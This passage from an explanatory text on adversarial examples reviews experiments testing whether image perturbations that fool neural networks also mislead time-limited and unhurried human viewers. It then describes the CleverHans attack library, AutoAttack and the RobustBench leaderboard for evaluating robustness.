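| False | A photograph from neither class, with a perturbation towards one of them | 40 | Tests whether the attacker can steer a choice between two wrong answers |

An ε of 32 is twice the largest value that Kurakin and colleagues used for their printed images, and people can see the change. The researchers wanted a perturbation large enough to transfer but too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the object. They compressed the brightness of the photographs to the range from 40 to 215, which left room to add or subtract up to 40 without exceeding the limits of an image file. They compressed the unaltered pictures in the same way, so the two sets did not differ in contrast before the perturbation.

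The upside-down perturbation is the more important control for the main test. It has the same strength and nearly the same texture as the original, but it no longer lines up with the picture. For instance, a change that blurs the edge of a cat's ear might end up on the carpet. If adversarial images cause errors only because noise makes a picture harder to see, the flipped version should cause about as many errors.

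In the false condition, neither available answer is correct. A participant in a cat and dog session might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and still have to choose "cat" or "dog". Half of these pictures had a perturbation towards each class, so someone who always pressed "dog" when unsure, or guessed at random, would match the attacker's target half the time. Noise that only made the aeroplane hard to recognise would also leave the rate at 50%. A higher rate suggests that the perturbation contains something dog-like that people can perceive.

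### How networks and people responded

Before testing people, Elsayed and colleagues tried the images on two networks they had not used to make them, an ordinary ResNet v2 50 and an adversarially trained Inception v3. The figures come from the slides of Elsayed's talk *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018).

| Network | Classes | Accuracy, image | Accuracy, flip | Accuracy, adv | Target class chosen, adv |
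|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet v2 50 | Cat/dog | 99% | 93% | 8.7% | 87% |
| ResNet v2 50 | Spider/snake | 98% | 91% | 9.4% | 85% |
| ResNet v2 50 | Broccoli/cabbage | 96% | 85% | 13% | 57% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Cat/dog | 99% | 95% | 6.0% | 89% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Spider/snake | 99% | 92% | 6.9% | 87% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Broccoli/cabbage | 100% | 94% | 17% | 74% |

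The adversarial images produced the target class in 57% to 89% of cases, and the images with flipped perturbations did so in at most 1.5%. The flipped perturbations lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, but they are a good control for networks because they almost never produced the target class.

In the false condition, people also chose the attacker's target class more often than chance for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. When the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on adversarial images than on unaltered or flipped ones.

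| Classes | People tested | People less accurate on adv than on flip | p-value for the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat/dog | 35 | 22 | below 0.001 |
| Spider/snake | 24 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli/cabbage | 32 | 23 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect. The counts of people are less decisive than the p-values. If both kinds of image were equally hard, and ignoring ties, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 22 of 35 people did worse on the adversarial ones, an 8% chance for at least 16 of 24, and a 1% chance for at least 23 of 32. The p-values are based on thousands of individual answers, which makes a smaller effect detectable, but averaging over all trials gives more weight to people who completed 950 trials than to those who completed 140. The best evidence for the result is that all three pairs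 differ in the same direction in both tests.

The spider and snake images produced the strongest bias in the false condition but the weakest evidence in the comparison with flipped images. This may be because fewer people took part in those sessions, or because biasing a guess and making people misidentify a visible animal are somewhat different effects.

### How large the effect is

The 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues shows the size of the effect on people only in charts. In notes on the paper, Tony Feng (2023) puts the bias in the false condition at 1 to 5 percentage points, so people chose the attacker's class in roughly 51% to 55% of trials instead of 50%. For the main test, Feng describes accuracy as similar for unaltered and flipped images and about 7 points lower for adversarial ones.

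Veerabadran and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2018 data fits the second reading. They estimated, with 95% confidence, that the error rates for adversarial and flipped images differed by 4 to 9 percentage points. Their calculation appears to treat each person's result on each pair of classes as a separate measurement, which gives 91 measurements from only 38 people, so the uncertainty may be somewhat greater than they reported.

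People made six or seven extra mistakes in every hundred glimpses, a modest effect compared with the networks' drop in accuracy from nearly 100% to between 6% and 17%. The comparison isn't exact, since the networks could also give answers outside the pair and people couldn't. But Elsayed also concluded in the slides that people are much more robust than the models, even with a brief display.

The published examples can make the effect look stronger. In one, 4 of the 6 people who briefly saw the adversarial version of a spider picture answered "snake", as did 1 of the 4 who saw the unaltered version. For another picture in the slides, 2 of 7 people answered "cat" to the unaltered version, all 7 to the adversarial version and 1 of 6 to the flipped version. With so few viewers per picture and thousands of trials to choose examples from, some pictures would show striking differences by chance,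 so these examples illustrate the effect well but add little evidence for it.

### Quick answers and slow ones

The team also measured how quickly people pressed a button. In the false condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, then for cats and dogs, and slowest for vegetables. The bias towards the attacker's class followed the same order, and was largest for spiders and snakes. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between response time and bias, and suggest that people felt more confident when the perturbation had worked.

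A correlation across three points is weak support for this, and people may react quickly to spiders and snakes for reasons unrelated to the attack. The comparison within each pair is more informative. When the researchers split the answers into thirds by speed, the bias was clear in the fastest third but not statistically significant in the slowest.

When the correct answer was available, the pattern reversed, and people took longer over adversarial images than over unaltered or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers propose that an altered cat image contains evidence for both "cat" and "dog", which compete and slow the decision. An aeroplane image contains little real evidence for either, so a hint of "dog" makes the choice easier. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the team did not test it separately.

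Looking through the images, the researchers noticed that the attack often broke up the edges of objects, strengthened other edges, altered textures, and exploited dark areas, where a given change in pixel value is easier to see. They did not run controlled experiments on which changes misled people.

### Does the perturbation mislead people or hide the animal?

One conference reviewer thought the results might only reflect how alike cats and dogs look in a brief glimpse. But that resemblance would cause mistakes with unaltered and flipped images too, so it can't by itself explain why the adversarial versions caused more.

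Veerabadran and colleagues raised a better objection to their own team's earlier experiment. An attack that turns "cat" into "dog" may concentrate its changes on the parts that distinguish the two, such as the face, and at an ε of 32 those changes could hide useful detail. Turning the perturbation upside down moves much of it off the face. People would then make more mistakes on the adversarial image than on the one with the flipped perturbation, even if the adversarial image contained nothing dog-like.

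They checked this by showing 50 people online adversarial and flipped versions of cat and dog images, with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the adversarial images and 8.9% for the flipped ones. The researchers accept that hidden detail may account for some of the 2018 effect. It is hard to say how much, because a perturbation that really looks like a dog could also cause a few extra errors when people have no time limit.

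The false condition is less exposed to this objection, because covering up parts of an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The selection of its pictures may be a weakness, though. Elsayed and colleagues kept only pictures for which the attack had succeeded on at least seven of the ten networks. A picture of a garden hose might pass this test easily with "snake" as the target and fail it with "spider", and people would lean towards "snake" for a hose even without any perturbation. The experiment included no unaltered versions of these pictures to rule this out. With an ε of 40 and full access to the networks, the attack probably succeeded on nearly every picture, in which case the selection would matter little. But the bias is only a few points, so even a small selection effect might explain it.

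### Were people fooled, or did the picture change?

If someone alters a photograph of a cat until people call it a dog, it isn't obvious that those people are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues contrast this with whether a number is prime, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. For altered photographs, they rely on the convention that the original label remains correct.

They treat the original label as correct because people who can look for as long as they like generally still give it. On this view, the picture has kept its class, and people who gave a different answer after a brief look were mistaken. Four of 6 people had taken the spider for a snake, but none of 13 people in a later survey answered "snake" when they could study the picture. In the untimed test with cats and dogs, people also gave the original label for more than 86% of the adversarial images.

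Judging hurried viewers' answers against those of unhurried viewers is reasonable, but it limits what the experiment can find. A mistake counts as an error only if it goes away with more time. If a perturbation also misled everyone who studied the picture, the method couldn't distinguish a perfect deception from a picture that had become something else. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need a better source of truth than human labels.

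The researchers' best-known picture shows a cat beside an altered version that looks like a dog however long one looks. One can argue that the altered version is still a picture of a cat, because it keeps the cat's long white whiskers and the original line between the top of its head and the wall. One can also argue that the attack has drawn a crude dog over the cat. The researchers did not use this picture in the experiment.

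### From "human vision" to "time-limited humans"

The picture nevertheless shaped how others understood the work. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018) presented it as one of the first photographs designed to fool both people and computer vision. Readers could easily have concluded that all the images worked as well as this one, even with no limit on viewing time.

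The first version's title also overstated the experiment's result by claiming to fool "human" vision. The later title specifies "time-limited humans", and the abstract no longer describes the images as the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans. The new title is more accurate because, according to the slides, the transfer "mostly vanishes" when people see the images for a long time. However, the published conclusion became bolder, claiming that the study corrects a widespread assumption that only machine learning classifiers, not human judgement, are susceptible to adversarial examples.

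Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why more time helps. The brain's feedback connections may make people more robust, in which case engineers could try adding similar connections to networks. Or people may remain vulnerable to other images that an attack on purely feedforward networks can't find. The 2018 experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it used no networks with feedback and no attack designed for people with more time to look.

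The researchers also warned that someone might influence an election by altering a politician's photograph so that voters see the person as unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the seven, raised this concern again in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, and named targeted manipulation of people as one of his biggest fears about AI.

The 2018 results give this scenario little direct support. Participants saw each picture for a fifteenth of a second, with a visible perturbation, and chose between two kinds of animal or vegetable. Voters can look at a campaign photograph for as long as they like. ImageNet also has no class for trustworthiness, so an attacker would first need a model that predicts how trustworthy people find a face, and would then have to show that a perturbation designed on it shifts people's judgement. Veerabadran and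 colleagues later found small effects without a time limit, but they still describe it as an open question whether such attacks can influence anything like trust.

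## Does the effect on people last without a time limit, and what explains it?

People with unlimited time still lean slightly towards the attacker's class when choosing between two versions of a picture, even if no pixel value has changed by more than 2 units. Changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect and can make most people report a different animal. These networks rely more on features that people also use, so an attack on them has to alter something people can see.

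Later studies are also relevant to the two explanations Elsayed and colleagues offered for why their effect faded with longer viewing. One is that feedback in the brain protects against the attacks, and the other is that the networks' feedforward design limits them.

### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people online to guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that show no real object but a network labels with high confidence. In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random label from the same set of 48 patterns, and picked the network's 74% of the time. In a harder version with all 48 labels on screen, 88% of participants did better than chance.

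The 88% is a share of people, not of answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on only 2 of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people chose the network's label:

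| Images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a LaVAN patch in the corner | 73.5% | 50% |
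| Athalye and colleagues' 3D objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance throughout, but with 48 labels to choose from, no participant matched the network on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they hand-picked alternatives to the network's label that matched visible features of the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for an orange curve that a network labelled "volcano". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. In another, they generated new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, and people agreed with the networks at chance level. Agreement was no better for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With hand-picked alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

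Hand-picked alternatives make the test severe. If people fail it, the image doesn't single out one label for them, but they may still see something volcano-like in an orange curve. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction between looking like something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their experiments measure what an image looks like to people, so even high agreement wouldn't show that people had misperceived it. They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, where the changes are tiny and cover the whole picture.

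### Two versions of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small changes of that kind, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They showed participants two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. They used six networks to design the changes, and applied expectation over transformation because online participants have different screens and sit at different distances. About 390 people took part in each of three tests.

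| Versions shown | Example question | Choices matching the attack, above 50% | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points | One version may simply be sharper |
| Another object changed towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points | People may pick the more distorted version |
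| Another object changed towards "cat", and the same object changed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points | The question may seem meaningless |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four values of ε. The third test is the most convincing because people's answers about the same pair depended on which class the question named. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures can't explain this.

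At an ε of 2, people in the third test chose the option that matched the attack 52% of the time, as would be expected if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices and people guessed the rest. A network that the researchers had not used to design the images chose the matching option 85.3% of the time.

These results show a statistical bias in forced choices, with no sign that people saw a different object. Neither version contradicted what the photograph showed, so even a faint cue could influence the choice. When people classified the altered images one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at an ε of 16.

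### Changes that alter the answer itself

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported much larger effects the same year in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They designed image changes using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Their 119 participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal, which always included the original.

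The researchers limited the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each picture has 150,528 values, so their main limit of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 units per value on the 0 to 255 scale. An L2 limit allows the attack to concentrate its changes in a few places, which a max-norm limit prevents. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by an L2 norm of about 130. Random noise with a norm of 30 doesn't affect how people classify a picture.

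At this limit, changes designed on an adversarially trained network made people report something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending the picture with a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, didn't work either. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain the result.

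The attack also worked on other kinds of starting picture. The target animal accounted for 55% of reports when the attack started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from random noise, though noise often failed to produce a convincing picture of some animals.

This is much stronger evidence of changed perception than a bias of a few points, since people gave up a correct answer that was available to them. It is less clear whether they were fooled. Some of the pictures may have become pictures of another animal, in which case the participants were right. Settling this would require knowing whether unhurried viewers still name the original animal, but Gaziv and colleagues tested viewing times only up to 800 milliseconds.

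The same doubt can arise at the perturbation limits used in ordinary robustness tests. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one defended model, with an ε of 8, "not infrequently" changed what people saw in similar ways. The researchers judged this by inspecting the images themselves and did not run an experiment with viewers.

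### Feedback, or the wrong kind of attack?

The effect that Gaziv and colleagues found was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds. If the brain's feedback connections protected people against adversarial changes in general, the longer look should have weakened it. Attacks made with ResNet-50 also affected people, even though that model has no feedback connections.

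This partly supports the second of the 2018 explanations. People with more time are still vulnerable to some changes, which the 2018 attacks did not find. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the attacks missed these changes because of the networks' feedforward design, but the later results point to how the networks were trained.

Feedback may still help people ignore the perturbations that ordinary networks produce. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which adding feedback or sideways connections made networks more robust. These experiments did not compare attacks designed on networks with and without feedback, so its contribution remains unmeasured. A direct test would also need pictures whose original label is still clearly correct, because feedback can't be expected to preserve a label that no longer fits the picture.

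### Why attacks on adversarially trained networks carry over

Dujmović and colleagues describe an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that networks rely on "non-robust features". These are patterns that really do help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training discourages their use. It looks for the weights w that minimise

E[ max J(X + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over all changes δ within the training limit

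where E is the average over training pictures. The network has to do well even after an attacker has made the worst change allowed.

Suppose pictures of cats and dogs differ in two ways. A faint texture raises certain pixel values by 1 in the cat pictures and lowers them by 1 in the dog pictures, and the outline of the ears changes other values by 60. An ordinary network can use both clues. An attacker with an ε of 2 can turn the cat texture into the dog texture completely but can hardly alter the ears. Adversarial training at that ε therefore teaches the network to ignore the texture and rely on the ears.

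When an attacker tries to turn "cat" into "dog", the ordinary network's gradient points largely to the texture, where people don't notice changes. The adversarially trained network's gradient points to the ears, so the attacker has to redraw them, and people see the difference. This also explains why the attack needs a larger limit than the training did. Gaziv and colleagues trained their most effective network against changes with an L2 norm of 3, then allowed the attack to make changes ten times as large.

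The amount of adversarial training also mattered. Changes designed on a network trained with a limit of 1 had less effect on people, as the explanation predicts. But changes of the same size were also less disruptive with a training limit of 10 than with a limit of 3, so more robust training doesn't always make the attack more effective on people.

The network's design may also matter. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks from convolutional networks with attacks from self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture. In separate tests, people's choices matched the target of the two kinds of attack at similar rates, 51.5% and 52.5%. When people saw one of each side by side, both aimed at the same class, they chose the self-attention version as the better likeness about 60% to 63% of the time.

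The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edges. This fits the idea that shape-based attacks influence people more. But these perturbations may also have been easier to see, which could have given them an advantage in a direct comparison without making them much more effective on their own.

### Evidence from neurons

Experiments on macaques can test the explanation without asking the animals to label images. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. They fitted a network model to each monkey's neural responses and used it to design subtle changes to new photographs. The changes were meant to raise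 activity at one recording site without changing activity at neighbouring sites.

In one experiment, a site that normally recorded between 54 and 294 spikes per second, depending on the photograph, averaged 514 for the altered versions. The other sites changed much less. Across six experiments on three monkeys, the effect was generally weaker and less precise than the model predicted. These results show that changes that are hard to notice can strongly affect the visual system, but the monkeys didn't report what they saw.

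Prince (2025), in *Parametric control along encoding axes IT*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The two networks predicted macaque neural responses to natural images about equally well but differed greatly in how well they could control those responses. A related conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, reports that images designed using the adversarially trained network controlled the neurons' firing precisely.

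According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that fail to control brain responses tend to change very fine details of an image, which affects neurons less. A network can therefore predict the brain's responses to ordinary photographs while relying partly on patterns that the brain hardly responds to.

The evidence in people is so far indirect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) fitted networks to brain scans of four people and attacked the fitted models. Perturbations designed on ordinary networks generally failed to transfer to other models, but those designed on adversarially trained networks transferred and made recognisable changes to the pictures. The researchers didn't show these pictures to anyone in a scanner, so the human brain's response to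 them is still a prediction.

Adversarially trained networks may also be useful for teaching. *L-WISE* (2024) uses them to select and enhance pictures so that people learn visual categories more easily, the reverse of an attack that makes a category harder to recognise.

### Robust networks still classify differently from people

A network can share some features with people and still draw different boundaries between classes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. One might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with no time limit.

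Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to divide it from another network. The majority answer of other viewers matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' near-chance results are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because the two networks being compared on each picture always gave opposite answers. A person who disagreed with one had to agree with the other, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have scored well above 50% by matching people consistently, but none did.

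A fairer comparison uses seventeen other adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training constrains a network only near the photographs it learns from, and the generated pictures lay well outside that region.

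## What does the CleverHans library do, and why was a shared library needed?

CleverHans is a free software library of attacks that research groups can run on their own models. A model's accuracy under attack depends partly on how the attack is programmed, so results are easier to compare when groups use the same code. Withstanding every attack in the library doesn't prove that a model is robust, because it may still fail against another attack.

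### Robust model or faulty attack?

Suppose a research group announces a defence that keeps 80% accuracy against the fast method at ε = 8. Readers can't tell from the published accuracy whether the network resists the attack or the group made a programming mistake. For example, many networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, so the program has to convert ε to 8/255, or about 0.031. If it divides by 255 twice, the attack changes each value by only about 0.00012, and almost any network passes the test.

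A bug in an attack makes the defence look better, so the defence's designers have less reason to look for it than for most machine learning bugs, which make results worse. Papernot and colleagues wrote that a shared library was needed because, without a standard implementation, a good result may "merely indicate a weak implementation" of the attack, so results from different programs aren't comparable.

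### The horse behind the name

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, unconscious changes in the questioner's posture.

The CleverHans documentation traces the name to *Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms*, a talk by Bob Sturm, who studied programs that classify music. Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a program that recognised seven kinds of rhythm with 88% accuracy. Rhythm and tempo were closely linked in its recordings, and the program had learned only to estimate the tempo. After slight changes to the tempo, it did no better than chance. Adversarial examples can expose a similar problem in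 image classifiers that rely on non-robust features.

### From OpenAI to Toronto

Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, released CleverHans 0.1 in October 2016 with Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University. The code was first kept in OpenAI's account on GitHub, a site for sharing software. By 2018 it had moved to the account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and new contributors had to sign a Google licence agreement.

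The 2018 documentation for CleverHans lists 25 main contributors. Seven of them had worked at Google Brain, two as interns. The repository had a folder of example programs, including a toolkit for the NIPS 2017 competition.

The CleverHans Lab, Papernot's research group at the University of Toronto, later took over the library. Version 4.0.0 supports PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, three widely used systems for building neural networks, but no longer supports TensorFlow 1, which the original code required. Snyk's *cleverhans*, a page that tracks the software's releases, dates this version to July 2021.

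No newer version has followed, and development has practically stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, an automated summary of the repository with figures from the second half of 2025, lists no commits (recorded changes to the code) in the preceding year. Goodfellow and Papernot made about half of the 2,476 commits in the project's history. The documentation still describes the library as "under continual development", but the newest Python version it lists as tested is 3.6, which has had no security updates since 2021. People still download the library about 1,700 times a month. In 2026 it is best regarded as a usable archive of reference code.

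### How the code works

Version 2.1.0, which Papernot and colleagues described in 2018, puts a wrapper around each model so that every attack can use it in the same way. The wrapper takes a batch of images and returns the model's logits or probabilities. A researcher then creates an attack object for that model and gives it parameters such as ε. In simplified form, a test looks like this:

```
model  = wrap(network)
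attack = FastGradientMethod(model)

x_adv    = attack.generate(x, eps=0.3, clip_min=0, clip_max=1)
accuracy = share of x_adv that the model labels correctly
```

Here `x` is a batch of test images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the two clip settings keep the altered values in that range. To try a stronger attack, the researcher replaces `FastGradientMethod` with `ProjectedGradientDescent` and adds a step size and a number of steps.

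The wrapper has to distinguish logits from probabilities, because a program that treats probabilities as logits applies the softmax twice. With ten classes, the loss would then lie between 1.46 and 2.46, however right or wrong the network was. An attack that weighs the loss against the size of the change to the input would greatly underestimate the benefit of a larger change. According to release notes collected by Safety CLI, the library's own attacks didn't treat logits and probabilities consistently until version 3.0.

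The example above doesn't give the attack the correct labels, so the fast method in CleverHans defaults to using the model's own predictions. This avoids a problem that Kurakin and colleagues had described in their companion study on ImageNet. If a one-step attack uses the correct label, the perturbation depends on that label, and a network trained on such images can learn to read the label from the perturbation. The network may then score higher on adversarial images than on clean ones.

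For adversarial training, the same attack object goes inside the training loop:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    x_adv = attack.generate(x, eps=0.3, clip_min=0, clip_max=1)
    loss  = 0.5 * J(model(x), y) + 0.5 * J(model(x_adv), y)
    change the model's weights to lower the loss
```

This is the average of two losses that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

### The main attacks

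| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Fast method | Takes a single step of size ε |
| Basic iterative method | Takes many small steps, clipping after each |
| Projected gradient descent | Does the same, usually from a random starting point within the limit |
| Momentum iterative method | Follows a running average of past gradients |
| L-BFGS | Uses a general-purpose optimiser to find a small change that produces a chosen label |
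| Carlini–Wagner | Looks for the smallest change that raises one logit above another |
| Elastic net | Extends Carlini–Wagner with a penalty that favours changing fewer pixel values |
| DeepFool | Treats the network as linear nearby and steps towards the closest decision boundary, then repeats |
| Saliency map (JSMA) | Makes large changes to a few pixels that strongly affect the target's score |
| SPSA | Estimates the gradient from the model's outputs after small random shifts |

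Some of these attacks keep the change within a fixed limit, ε, and are measured by the model's remaining accuracy. Others, such as Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and are measured by the typical size of that change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names this mixture of measures as one reason results from different papers are hard to compare.

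### What researchers should report

The CleverHans project asks researchers to use a numbered release and to report its version, the attack and all the attack's settings. It also asks them to use the same version as any earlier publication they compare their results with. The project's sample sentence gives an accuracy of 71.3% against `FastGradientMethod` with "a max-norm eps of 0.3", using version 2.1.0. The 71.3% is only a placeholder, since the documentation for versions 1.0.0 and 4.0.0 gives the same figure.

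The sample sentence also shows that the rule guarantees little. It omits the dataset and the network, which another group would need to repeat the test. Even with those details, the result would apply only to a weak one-step attack. A network that scores 71.3% against the fast method could score close to zero against projected gradient descent at the same ε.

Version numbers are useful because shared code has bugs too. Under the project's rules, the last digit should change only for fixes that don't alter benchmark results. But version 3.0.1 fixed a bug in the ε setting of projected gradient descent, and that fix could easily have altered some results. If a paper reports using version 3.0.0, readers know its results may need checking.

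### What later tools standardised

Other libraries made attacks easier to run or covered more kinds of attack. Foolbox offers gradient-based attacks and attacks that need only the model's final answer. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) presented a fast version for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, nearly a year before CleverHans 4.0.0 supported the same three. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers adversarial examples and also tampering with training data, copying a model, and extracting information about its training data.

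With any of these libraries, researchers still choose the attacks and settings, and can choose weak ones. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, fixes both in advance. It runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
- a targeted version of Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio
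- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares and needs no gradients

The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network's three highest logits are 10, 4 and 1, and the highest belongs to the correct class. Multiplying all its logits by 100 doesn't change any answer, but the network becomes so confident that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and the attack stalls. In its untargeted form, the ratio is

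DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it equals −6/9, or −0.67, before and after the multiplication, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of the original evaluations had therefore used attacks that were too weak.

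Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It also fixes the dataset and ε, and offers many of the tested models for download. Its rules generally exclude three kinds of defence that often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust: those with zero gradients, those that involve randomness, and those that run an optimisation for every input. These are the leading networks by accuracy under attack:

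| Dataset | ε | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes) | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Undefended networks score 0% under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Defences have improved considerably since 2019, when the best CIFAR-10 entry scored 59.53%, but the current leader dates from 2024. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

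### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

R(ε) = share of images X for which f(X + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An attack A tries only some of these changes, so the accuracy it leaves can't be lower than the true value:

R_A(ε) ≥ R(ε)

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. AutoAttack reduces this problem by counting an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail. If one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images, and another succeeds on 25, including 15 that the first missed, the two together leave 55 images, compared with 70 or 75 for either attack alone. But this count is still only an upper limit on how many images are safe, because a different attack might succeed on more of them. Papernot and colleagues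 therefore went too far when they suggested that high accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark shows that a model is robust.

A network's measured accuracy under attack can depend on which attack is used. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, one network kept 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures under Foolbox's projected gradient descent, but two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced it to 52%. The difference is only three pictures, but a gap of six percentage points would be enough to change the order of many entries on the leaderboard.

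AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A technique called MeanSparse removes small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. Where it does so, small changes to the signals don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no guidance. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it in first place. An adapted attack, which replaces the flat parts with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients, lowers this to 73.10% and moves the network to second. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard shows the same pattern, with a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel, whose comparison uses the AutoAttack scores, still calls the CIFAR-10 version the most robust model.

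Newer attacks have also done better than AutoAttack on models not designed to resist it. Talluri cites one that did so on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that designers may tune their defences to AutoAttack, and they welcome adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. But adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, so Croce and colleagues treat them and AutoAttack as complementary.

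These tests also measure resistance only to the kinds of change they allow. A high score at ε = 8 is not evidence that a network would resist the toaster patch, which can change the pixels it covers by any amount. In a separate benchmark that Talluri describes, researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing.

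### Guidelines for testing a defence

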